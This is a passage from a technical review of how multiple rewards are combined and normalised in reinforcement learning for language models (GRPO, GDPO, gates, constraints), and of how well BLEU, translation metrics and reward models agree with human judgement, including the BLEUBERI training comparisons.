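GDPO also distinguishes cases that GRPO treats alike. Suppose a group has two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. GRPO gives the better answer the same advantage whether it wins on one reward or both, while GDPO gives it twice as much for winning on both. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves more generally that GRPO can't distinguish two combinations of rewards with the same weighted total, whereas normalising each reward separately usually can. One exception is a group of three answers, with equally weighted rewards, in which two answers satisfy only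 the first reward and the third satisfies only the second. The two sets of standardised scores are exact opposites and cancel, so GDPO's advantages are all zero, although Liu and colleagues, who give this example, expect them to be non-zero.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a further problem with the plain sum when two rewards conflict. Their differences cancel in the total, so its standard deviation shrinks towards zero. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, which magnifies whatever differences are left, including noise. GDPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's total, so a group in which the rewards conflict gets a smaller update than one in which they agree.

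Separate normalisation can exaggerate small differences. If the BLEU scores in the example were 0.310, 0.325, 0.320 and 0.335, the standardised scores would be the same, and differences of one or two BLEU points would still move D from last place to second. This would override a developer's choice of weights meant to make small BLEU differences count for little. Ichihara and colleagues also acknowledge that giving the rewards equal influence is a poor choice if one is much less trustworthy than the other.

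GDPO's gains also look less certain in another team's experiments. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models with seven rewards, including one for structural similarity to a reference program. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at 7 billion. Their own method beat both at every size, leading GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. It divides the plain sum of rewards by the square root of the summed correlations between the rewards. This changes the size of each group's update but not the order of the answers, so A would still come first in the four-answer example.

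Developers can also keep only the ranks of the preference scores, since comparisons don't reliably measure the gaps between scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such method, GOPO. It works much like the win rates in *Pref-GRPO*, and neither can correct a wrong order.

### When a second reward blocks an exploit

Suppose a trick raises the preference score by *a* and lowers BLEU by *b*. In a weighted sum it stops paying once

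$$w_{\text{BLEU}}\,b > w_{\text{pref}}\,a.$$

Suppose a translation gains 1 point of preference reward and loses 0.15 BLEU by adding lines that aren't in the source. With equal weights, the plain sum still rewards the added lines. If each reward is first normalised by its standard deviation within the group of four answers, the gain is 0.78 and the loss is 1.66, so adding the lines lowers the total. No weighting helps if an error raises both rewards, so the second reward has to fail on different texts from the first. For example, a reward model that measures only fluency and a BLEU score against "the cat sat on the mat" will both give "the cat sat on the hat" a high score.

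Ichihara and colleagues' instruction-following experiment closely resembles this report's main case. They combined a preference reward from a model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for staying near the length of a reference answer. For Qwen, training on the plain sum raised the preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. When each reward was normalised separately, the scores were 5.51 and 0.44, almost unchanged from the start. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for two conflicting rewards. The policy did not exploit the preference model's bias towards long answers, but it also learned very little, and without an independent measure of quality there is no evidence that its answers improved.

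A second reward can also create an exploit that the first alone would have discouraged. In the English-to-Chinese experiments, the readability reward was TRank, which works across languages. Before training, 14.7% of the Llama model's outputs weren't in Chinese. Training on the plain sum of BLEURT and TRank raised this share to 68.7%, while separate normalisation lowered it to 5.6%. Adding a large penalty for non-Chinese output closed this loophole, and the method of normalisation then made little difference. The plain sum produced only 1.2% non-Chinese text, and its win rate against the starting model rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for separate normalisation.

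### Gates

A gate pays one reward only when another reaches a threshold *t*:

$$\tilde r_k=r_k\cdot\mathbf 1[r_l\ge t],$$

where the bracketed term equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't.

Liu and colleagues tested gates on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to learn, and the policies learned it first, which hurt correctness. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a seven-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. In GRPO, this may be partly because only the length reward varies when every answer in a group is wrong, and its weight then cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. That can't be the whole explanation, since GDPO applies its weights after normalising and changing them had just as little effect.

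With a gate, a short wrong answer earns nothing. These were the results on AIME, a mathematics competition:

| Length reward | GRPO: correct | GRPO: too long | GDPO: correct | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Paid only for correct short answers | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Before training, the model solved 55.4% of problems and exceeded the length limit 85.6% of the time. Only GDPO combined with the gate improved on this accuracy, and it did so by allowing more long answers.

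A stricter gate requires an answer to meet every condition. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) takes the minimum of three yes-or-no rewards for format, length and diversity, so an answer that fails any one of them gets zero. Taking the minimum works here because the three rewards share a scale. In the four-answer example, the minimum of the preference score and BLEU is always BLEU, so the preference reward would have no effect.

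Preference rewards are awkward to gate because their zero point is arbitrary. If the developer gives the preference score only when BLEU is at least 0.25, answer A gets 0 and the others keep 5.2, 4.0 and 2.7, so A comes last as intended. Subtracting 10 from every preference score changes nothing about what the reward model learned, but the other three answers then get −4.8, −6.0 and −7.3, so A comes first even though it is the only one that failed the test. A developer can avoid this by giving failed answers a score below the lowest in the group. Even then, the gate would exclude good translations whose wording differs from the reference.

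### Constraints and changing weights

A constraint sets a target for a reward instead of a fixed weight. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach to composite rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. The idea is that each reward is a useful guide only up to some level, and that training should stop raising it there. In the version that *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes, the policy stays as close as possible to its starting point while its rewards meet their targets *θₖ*. In standard Lagrangian form, this is

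$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\mu}\; -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\sum_k \mu_k\big(\mathbb{E}[r_k]-\theta_k\big).$$

The multipliers *μₖ* act as self-adjusting weights. Each weight grows while its reward's average is below the target and shrinks once the average exceeds it. If the target is exact rather than a minimum, the weight can become negative and push the reward back down.

The targets are hard to find. One way is to train a policy with no KL penalty, plot an independent measure of quality against the reward, and take the reward where quality peaks. That requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which the developer lacked in the first place. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that correlation between the rewards shifts these peaks considerably, so targets found for each reward separately may be wrong for the combination. They therefore propose a search that adjusts the targets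 during a single run.

In *Optimizing Language Models with Fair and Stable Reward Composition in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared constrained training, fixed weights and their own method, Fast RL. They trained GPT-2, a small older language model, on everyday dialogue. With METEOR and intent as the rewards, all three methods were stable. Adding BLEU made constrained training unstable and sharply lowered its evaluation score, while the other two remained stable. Average BLEU was around 0.002 to 0.004, because a good reply can share almost no wording with the reference. A target for such a small value may be hard to maintain. The evaluation score averaged six automatic metrics, including a version of BLEU, so it wasn't independent of the rewards.

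Fast RL raises the weight of whichever reward is currently lowest:

$$w_k \leftarrow \frac{w_k\,e^{-\lambda r_k}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\lambda r_j}}.$$

When GPT-4 chose among the three methods' replies to 50 dialogues, it picked Fast RL's 66% of the time, constrained training's 22% and fixed weights' 10%. There was no human evaluation. The formula also compares rewards on their raw scales, which is risky for a preference reward. The four answers average 4.5 on preference and 0.325 on BLEU. With equal starting weights and *λ* = 1, one update gives BLEU 98.5% of the weight, and the answers then rank D, B, C, A, the same order as BLEU alone gives. Li, Zhang and colleagues offer a variant that smooths the rewards and adds a bias towards chosen objectives, but the developer has to set the smoothing and the bias by hand.

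### Combining signals inside the reward model

Developers can also combine the signals while training the reward model. A network with two output heads shares its reading of the text between two scores. One general form trains the first head, *r*, on comparisons and the second, *b*, to predict a metric *m*:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)+\gamma\sum_{y\in\{y^+,y^-\}}\big(b(x,y)-m(y)\big)^2.$$

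*RIVAL* uses a two-headed model for subtitles. If the second head predicts BLEU without seeing the reference, it can score answers to prompts that have no reference. However, distribution shift can then affect it like any other learned score, and the developer still has to choose how to combine the two outputs.

Another approach gives the reference to a pairwise model as the opponent. *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (2026), a technical report from the Nanbeige LLM Lab at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes a model that reads two answers and predicts the difference *d* in their quality. The policy's reward is 1 if its answer *y* beats the reference answer *y*\* and 0 otherwise:

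$$r(x,y)=\mathbf 1\big[d(y,y^*)>0\big].$$

Because such models can favour whichever answer comes first, the developers add a penalty of (*d*(*y*₁, *y*₂) + *d*(*y*₂, *y*₁))² to the training loss. The penalty is zero only if swapping the answers changes only the sign of *d*.

This reward has a meaningful zero point, since the reference separates success from failure, and it doesn't penalise a good answer for using different words. The lab first trained its three-billion-parameter policy with an ordinary reward model that scores one answer at a time, which raised its score on Arena-Hard V2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 60.2 to 66.6. Training against reference answers then raised it to 73.8. On Multi-Challenge, a test of longer conversations, the score rose from 44.4 to 47.7 and then to 55.1. Coding performance fell from 66.0 to 65.6 in the last stage. Because the stages ran in sequence,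 the second gain includes the effect of additional training. Arena-Hard also resembles the reward, since it uses a language model to compare answers with a fixed baseline.

The pairwise model can still be wrong. It learned from pairs of answers, one from a strong model and one from a weak model, so it could have learned to recognise the strong model's style, although the lab filtered the pairs with a checklist. Progress also depends on the quality of the references, because once every answer in a group beats the reference, they all receive the same reward and the prompt no longer provides a training signal.

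## How well each reward agrees with human judgement before any training

The weight a reward should get in a mixture depends on how well it tracks quality. A developer can check this before training by using the reward to score pairs of texts that people have already compared and counting how often the preferred text scores higher.

### BLEU and reward models on chat answers

Chang and colleagues ran this check on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a request to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. After removing ties and very short or very long texts, they had 889 comparisons. They tested two open reward models from the Skywork series, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, and a baseline that always prefers the longer answer. The dataset has no reference answers, which BLEU requires, so they had nine language models write them.

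| Scorer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Longer answer wins | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Skywork reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model instead of 77.6%. This discrepancy matters little because, with 889 comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A gap of two or three points between BLEU and a reward model could therefore be due to chance, but the nine-point gap between BLEU with five references and the length baseline is almost certainly too large for that.

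Counting shared word sequences can work this well on open-ended requests because much of the judgement comes from the model that wrote the reference. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The answer the user preferred, like the reference, had a label for each language and gave the figure 6.1 billion. It scored 0.18, against 0.10 for the other answer. In another example, the user asked for a verdict in JSON, a structured data format, on some financial advice. Both answers called the advice fraudulent, but only one was in JSON, and BLEU scored it three times as high. In both cases a strong model had already got the facts and the format right in the reference, and BLEU measured how closely each answer resembled it.

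Two other reference-based metrics, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, agreed with users about as often as BLEU. Chang and colleagues also standardised BLEU and reward model scores across all the examples and averaged the two. With a single reference written by Claude, this average agreed with users more often than either score alone, so the two signals must make partly different mistakes. A mixed reward can help only when its signals differ in this way. But Chang and colleagues standardised across prompts, whereas *MO-GRPO* and *GDPO* standardise within each prompt's group of answers, so the same two signals would get different relative weights in training.

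### What makes a reference useful

References from the weakest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, made BLEU less accurate than choosing the longer answer. A strong model doesn't always write references that work well for BLEU either. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a far better model than its 69.5% score suggests, but its references were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers BLEU scored, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, the correlation between this length mismatch and agreement with users was −0.78.

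Chang and colleagues suspect that longer texts contain more unmatched word sequences, which obscure the useful ones. The brevity penalty in BLEU's formula may be another cause. With a 160-word reference, the penalty multiplies the scores of a 100-word and a 120-word answer by 0.55 and 0.72, which gives the longer answer an advantage of about 30%. With a 450-word reference, the multipliers are 0.030 and 0.064, which more than doubles the longer answer's score relative to the shorter one's. As references get longer, BLEU therefore behaves more like the length baseline. Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because precision alone agreed with users less well than the full formula.

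Agreement rose as the number of references increased to five. Part of that rise may come from which models wrote the references. The set of two came from Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, and the set of four was the first to include Claude's. Using five references adds at most about two points over the best single reference, and a developer has to pay for five times as many.

BLEU's agreement with human judgement also varies with the subject of the request. On a larger set of 18,219 comparisons, with Claude's references, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Two correct solutions can express the same quantity in different ways, and BLEU penalizes the difference in notation. This weakness matters less for training because a program can often check a mathematical answer directly.

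### When the human reference is no longer the best translation

Kim, Park and Kim (2026) argue in *REBEAL* that two long-standing assumptions in machine translation evaluation no longer hold: that the human reference is correct, and that it is better than the system translations it is used to score. Their evidence comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where annotators mark errors in the human reference just as they do in the systems' translations.

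The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. That year it ranked second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, and the two references for English to German ranked sixth and ninth of 19. Annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair, though that range also reflects differences in how the annotators worked.

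In 2024, the best system led the reference by only 0.13 to 0.43 points per segment, on a scale where a minor error deducts one point and a major error deducts five. English to German is the only language pair present in all three years, so part of the apparent change may come from the choice of languages.

Even slightly flawed references limit a metric reward, because BLEU and chrF penalise a policy for departing from the reference, including when the change improves the translation. A small policy can still learn a lot from such references, but one that already translates as well as the best systems of 2024 may have little to learn from them.

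Errors in the reference do more direct damage. Suppose the translator of the cat sentence had absent-mindedly written "the cat sat on the hat". Against this reference, the four candidates from the first section get these BLEU scores:

| Candidate | BLEU | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on a mat | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| a cat was sitting on the mat | 0 | −1.43 |
| the cat sat on the mat and purred | 0.52 | 0.03 |
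| the cat sat on the hat | 1 | 1.40 |

The update now reinforces almost nothing except the mistranslation. With the correct reference, BLEU already favoured that sentence, but its advantage was only 0.90.

### Whether metrics notice a bad reference

To find out how metrics respond to such errors, Kim and colleagues took 705 English segments with human-edited translations into each of German, Chinese and Korean, and corrupted these references in seven ways. They then scored the same machine translation against the clean and the corrupted reference. A metric fails on a segment if the translation scores higher against the corrupted one. Native speakers who compared samples of the two versions preferred the clean reference 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties. These are the failure rates for three metrics on five of the seven corruptions:

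| Corruption of the reference | chrF | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Neighbouring sentence from the same document added | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Meaning negated | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| Translation into another language | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| Names swapped for other names | 98% | 27% | 23% |

The learned metrics, which rely on multilingual networks, sometimes accept a reference in the wrong language, while chrF almost never does because hardly any characters match. Swapped names cause the most failures. When only one or a few names were wrong, XCOMET's failure rate rose to 38% and MetricX's to 30%. This case is also the most realistic, since 87% of the real reference segments with a marked name error contained exactly one.

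The chrF result is doubtful. Swapping names raised the score by an average of 43 points on a 100-point scale, but replacing a correct name with a wrong one removes only a few matching characters and should lower the score slightly. An increase of 43 points would require different wording throughout the sentence, and the paper's German example of a name swap does reword the rest of the sentence. This suggests a fault in the test data, which could also affect the results for the learned metrics because they were tested on the same references.

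Kim and colleagues also tested natural errors, using the two English-to-German references from 2024. They took 288 segments in which one reference had no marked errors, treated that reference as the translation and scored it against the other, which was clean in 73 segments and flawed in 215. The average chrF score was 59.9 against clean references and 52.2 against flawed ones. However, COMETKiwi's scores, which don't depend on the reference, fell even more relative to their spread. The segments with flawed references were probably harder, so the drop in chrF can't be attributed to the flaws alone.

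The paper gives more weight to chrF's correlation with human scores, which fell from 0.14 with clean references to −0.16 with flawed ones. This is also hard to interpret, because translations with no marked errors should all have the same human score, leaving no variation for chrF to correlate with.

These tests don't directly show how a bad reference affects training, because they score the same translation against different references, while GRPO compares different translations against the same reference. GRPO cancels any shift common to a whole group, so a bad reference does harm only when it changes the order or relative spacing of the translations' scores. The closest test of this ranked nine translation systems using clean and corrupted references. With names swapped in the references, chrF reversed the order of six to eight of the 36 pairs of systems, depending on the language, and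 XCOMET and MetricX reversed one to three.

The same distinction matters for mixed rewards. Kim and colleagues found that averaging a learned metric with a QE model could not reduce the failure rate in their test, because the QE score is the same under both references and cancels out when the two scores are compared. In a GRPO group, the QE score differs between translations, so it could still favour the one with the right name. *REBEAL* includes no training runs that test this.

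### Where BLEU and chrF stand among translation metrics

Even with a good reference, BLEU and chrF are weak judges of individual translations. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, rank metrics by how much human work they can replace. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much better one system is than another. People score both systems' translations of a limited number of segments, and a metric scores many more. The metric's average over the larger set helps to correct for luck in the choice of the smaller one, while the human scores keep the estimate unbiased. If *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the human scores of the two translations of a segment, and *F*₁ and *F*₂ their metric scores, the share of human annotation saved is approximately

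$$\operatorname{Corr}(Y_1-Y_2,\;F_1-F_2)^2,$$

averaged over all pairs of systems. A saving of 15% means that 850 annotated segments give as precise an answer as 1,000 would without the metric.

Gao and colleagues also report how well each metric's scores correlate with human scores across different systems' translations of the same sentence. This is the closest equivalent to how GRPO compares outputs within a group. The table shows both measures on the WMT 2022 data for English to German and English to Russian. The MetricX row is for its largest version trained on error annotations.

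| Metric | Annotation saved, German | Annotation saved, Russian | Correlation within a sentence, German | Correlation within a sentence, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 15.5% | 13.5% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| COMET, 2022 version | 14.0% | 10.2% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| COMETKiwi (no reference) | 10.1% | 6.5% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| chrF | 2.7% | 2.0% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| BLEU | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

BLEU ranked 30th of 31 metrics for German and 26th of 30 for Russian by the amount of annotation saved, and chrF ranked 23rd and 21st. COMETKiwi saved several times as much annotation as either, without using a reference translation. However, the learned metrics have an advantage because their developers trained them on earlier human ratings of translations.

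The annotation savings exaggerate the differences between metrics because they depend on the square of the correlation. Squaring also discards the sign, so a metric that consistently preferred worse translations could still save annotation. The human scores would reveal the pattern, and the calculation would reverse it. Training doesn't correct a reward in this way, so the within-sentence correlations are the better guide for training. BLEU's within-sentence correlation is a little less than half of MetricX's.

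To compare these correlations roughly with the Chatbot Arena results, we can convert them to the share of pairs ranked correctly, which for normally distributed scores is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π for a correlation of *r*. That gives 56% for BLEU, 62% for COMETKiwi and 65% for MetricX. Human error scores are far from normally distributed, but BLEU clearly does much worse here than its 74.2% on chat answers. It had one reference instead of five, and the pairs were harder to rank because competing translation systems tend to produce similar sentences, whereas Chatbot Arena often pairs a strong model with a weak one, and Chang and colleagues had removed the ties. A policy's samples for one prompt are also similar, so the translation figures are probably closer to the accuracy to expect during training.

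Scoring more texts doesn't remove a metric's bias. Gao and colleagues used GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model for a score, to estimate the differences between systems. The estimates looked very precise, but their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

### Two research communities with the same problem

Translation researchers have tested their metrics against human judgement every year for well over a decade. Gehrmann argues that developers of reward models face the same problem but make little use of this work. He sampled up to 300 papers a year from each field between 2021 and 2025, and found that less than 10% of all citations were from one field to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other reward-model papers. These shares are approximate because he sorted the cited papers by keywords in their titles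 and abstracts, such as "metric" and "reward".

He then tested whether the separation has a cost. A multilingual version of RewardBench asks which of two translations people rated higher, and its creators concluded that the difficult pairs called for more sophisticated methods. They had not tried any translation metric. Gehrmann ran the 2022 version of COMETKiwi, which has 550 million parameters, against the two models that had done best:

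| Accuracy on difficult pairs | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse, 32 billion parameters | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| COMETKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

COMETKiwi was clearly the best at judging translations into Chinese and nearly matched the best for German, but it was the worst for English. This result supports Gehrmann's complaint that the benchmark lacked an obvious baseline. It doesn't show that metrics beat reward models at judging translation in general, particularly because the two models compared with COMETKiwi are general-purpose language models acting as judges.

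His other experiment used SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgements of summaries, to test whether a scorer can detect summaries that the article doesn't support. A metric trained on this kind of data reached a correlation of 0.59 with the human judgements, while the best prompted language model reached 0.50. Two of the prompted models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agreed on only 73%. The two models probably rely on similar features and so make some of the same mistakes. If one supplied the reward and the other judged the trained policy, the judge could overlook the errors that training had exploited.

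Gehrmann recommends testing new scorers on both fields' benchmarks. He also recommends that reward-model benchmarks start to test whether the size of a score difference is meaningful, as well as its direction. He doesn't want the fields to merge, because a scorer stops being a good measure of a model once developers train the model against it.

### Why agreement may not carry over to training

Errors too rare to affect an agreement study can come to dominate a training run, because training adjusts the policy to please the scorer, while the texts in the study were written without that aim. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a quirk that a reward model wrongly scores above everything else. The 889 Chatbot Arena pairs would contain about two such answers, and misjudging both would lower agreement by 0.2 percentage points. A training run with 105,000 samples, like that of Feng and colleagues,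 would produce about a hundred even if the policy never changed. But each one would get the highest score in its group, so GRPO would make the quirk more common in later groups.

A scorer's worst errors may therefore matter more than its average accuracy. Gehrmann cites a 2025 study by Frick and colleagues in which summaries that emphasized a reward model's weakest benchmark results predicted the quality of the trained policy better than averages did.

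Chang and colleagues also trained models on BLEU, so they could compare a reward's agreement with users to the results of training on it. Across references from five language models, the correlation between BLEU's agreement with users and the trained model's benchmark score was 0.34, which could easily be chance with only five points. The average of BLEU and a reward model had agreed with users better than either alone, but training on it produced a model no better than training on BLEU did.

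## Training on a metric reward alone, compared with a reward model

A metric's agreement with human judges only weakly predicts what a model will learn when the metric is used as a reward, so the metric has to be tested in training. A developer who has references can train on BLEU alone, so adding a reward model is justified only if the mixed reward does better. Early results with BLEU alone were discouraging, and more recent ones are good but need careful interpretation.

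### BLEU as a reward before large language models

Neural translation systems originally learned to predict each next word of a human reference, given the words before it. Such a system never has to continue from its own mistakes during training, and training doesn't optimise BLEU, the measure its developers will judge it by. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore used BLEU and ROUGE-2, a similar metric, directly as rewards. Their method builds on REINFORCE, an older algorithm that samples *k* outputs and changes the parameters *θ* by

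$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(y_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_i).$$

REINFORCE makes each sampled output more probable in proportion to its reward. This hardly works from a random start, because almost every sample is worthless. The survey *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018) describes a method that therefore starts with ordinary training, then applies REINFORCE to only the last few words of each sentence and extends that stretch in stages until it covers the whole sentence.

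*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to a much larger system and replaced BLEU with GLEU, a variant for single sentences. GLEU pools all sequences of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. "A cat was sitting on the mat" scores 0.32 under GLEU instead of 0, but the four cat sentences keep the same order, and the one with the hat still comes first, with 0.78. Like GRPO, the training subtracted the average reward of a group of samples, here 15, from each sample's reward. It also kept a small amount of ordinary next-word training for stability.

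Reinforcement learning raised the average BLEU of eight English-to-French models from 38.95 to 39.92, while the English-to-German average went from 24.67 to 24.60. Wu and colleagues then combined the eight French models and asked people to rate 500 translations from 0 to 6. Reinforcement learning had raised the combined system's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but its average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human reference translations scored 4.82, so there was room for improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that the sample was too small, that the gain in BLEU was too small for people to notice, or that BLEU doesn't match what people value. They left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

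Adjusting the search for translations achieved much of the same BLEU gain without reinforcement learning. When the system simply searched for the most probable translation, reinforcement learning raised BLEU on the development data from 30.3 to 32.0. When the search also corrected for length and untranslated source words, the gain from reinforcement learning shrank to 0.8 points, from 31.4 to 32.2.

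Later results were mixed. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Wu, Tian and colleagues called the method effective but unstable, and reported the best results at the time on one Chinese-to-English test. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) concluded that stronger baselines were difficult to improve on this way.

### Whether the reward does the work

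In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) raised a more basic doubt about whether the information in the reward causes the improvement. They trained a German-to-English system with REINFORCE and a BLEU reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, which carries no information about quality, the score rose to 30.72.

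They attribute this to REINFORCE making a model's most likely words even more likely. Suppose the most likely next word has a probability of 0.9, and every word gets a reward of 1. In 90% of samples the model draws that word, and the update raises its raw score by an amount proportional to 0.1. In the other 10% the model draws a different word, and the update lowers the most likely word's score by an amount proportional to 0.9. These changes cancel on average, but any single update is nine times as likely to raise the score as to lower it. A translation system rarely trains on the same context more than a few times, so in most contexts the score only goes up. After training on BLEU, the average entropy of the model's next-word predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, had fallen from 3.45 to 2.82. More concentrated predictions can raise BLEU by themselves.

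Choshen and colleagues also found that REINFORCE seldom discovers a better word if the model gives that word a low probability. In simulations, it made the best word the most probable within 100,000 steps only if that word started as the second most probable. In the real system, when the model's top-ranked word was wrong, the right word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) re-examined this criticism in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. A constant reward would not work as a test for GRPO, because tied rewards produce no update. The closest equivalent is a random reward, which the BLEUBERI experiments include.

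### ROUGE against a learned reward

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made an early direct comparison between a metric and a learned reward in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained reward models on them, and compared these models with ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording a text recovers. The test involved no reinforcement learning. For each post, they sampled several summaries, kept the one that scored highest under ROUGE or a reward model, and had people compare it with the reference. As the number of samples grew, quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under the reward models, and at a substantially lower level.

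ROUGE also became less accurate as the summaries improved. It agreed with the labellers on about 57% of pairs written by supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs written by a policy trained on human preferences, which is no better than guessing. The reward models still agreed with the labellers on 62% of those pairs.

The references probably account for much of this. They were the posters' own summaries, and labellers gave 23% of them the top mark on a seven-point scale. A supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters got the top mark for 20% of its summaries, and a policy of the same size trained with the reward model got it for 45%. A policy that matched the references perfectly would therefore have improved very little on the supervised model. But when Stiennon and colleagues optimised an earlier version of the learned reward too hard, the summaries got worse, and the reward's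 scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

### The BLEUBERI training runs

Chang and colleagues started from models with much more to learn from their references. Two were the pretrained 7- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, before the developer's instruction training. The third was Llama-3.1-8B, which they first fine-tuned on 50,000 prompts and answers because it could barely handle chat requests.

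The data for reinforcement learning came from the same 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks from the public Tulu 3 collection. Each prompt had a reference answer. People wrote 45% of these answers, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. Each starting model answered all the prompts, and training used the 5,000 prompts whose answers had the lowest BLEU scores. GRPO went through these prompts once in 1,250 steps, each with four prompts and eight answers per prompt.

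The baselines were GRPO with the eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, GRPO with random rewards between 0 and 1, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the reference answers. The table shows average scores over four benchmarks of open-ended requests, all scored by the language model GPT-4.1 mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
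| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own instruction-tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with the random reward raised the larger Qwen model's score by one point and lowered the smaller one's by more than four. The gains from BLEU therefore depend on the reward, unlike the gains Choshen and colleagues suspected, which appear with any reward.

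Training the larger Qwen model with BLEU achieved almost 90% of the improvement from training it with the reward model. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. The two trained versions scored within a point of each other on the other three benchmarks. The smaller Qwen model scored lower with BLEU than with the reward model on all four benchmarks, and BLEU achieved about 60% of the reward model's improvement. Llama scored slightly higher with BLEU, but that result is fragile. When Chang and colleagues retrained Llama with the reward model on prompts chosen using the reward model's scores, Llama's average dropped from 31.6 to 27.8.

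On the creative tasks in one benchmark, training with BLEU raised the larger Qwen model's score from 51.3 to 66.7, and training with the reward model raised it to 67.2. The gain with BLEU was this large even though the use of a single reference might be expected to discourage original answers.

After training with BLEU as the reward, the larger Qwen model also began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the smaller one 52%, although fewer than 1% of the references contain the word. Models trained with the reward model most often opened with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency left over from pretraining. This could happen if answers that open this way usually go on to address the request. The rest of the answer would then score well on BLEU, and GRPO would reinforce the opening along with it.

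### What the result depends on

The main alternative to a BLEU reward in these experiments is supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same references but needs no sampling or scoring. In the paper's main results, fine-tuning gets a single pass over the data, or roughly an eighth of GRPO's steps. With the same number of steps, fine-tuning beat BLEU by 1.2 points on the larger Qwen model and 3.9 on the smaller one, and tied with it on Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair. Still, on these benchmarks, a developer with good references has little reason to prefer BLEU to fine-tuning.

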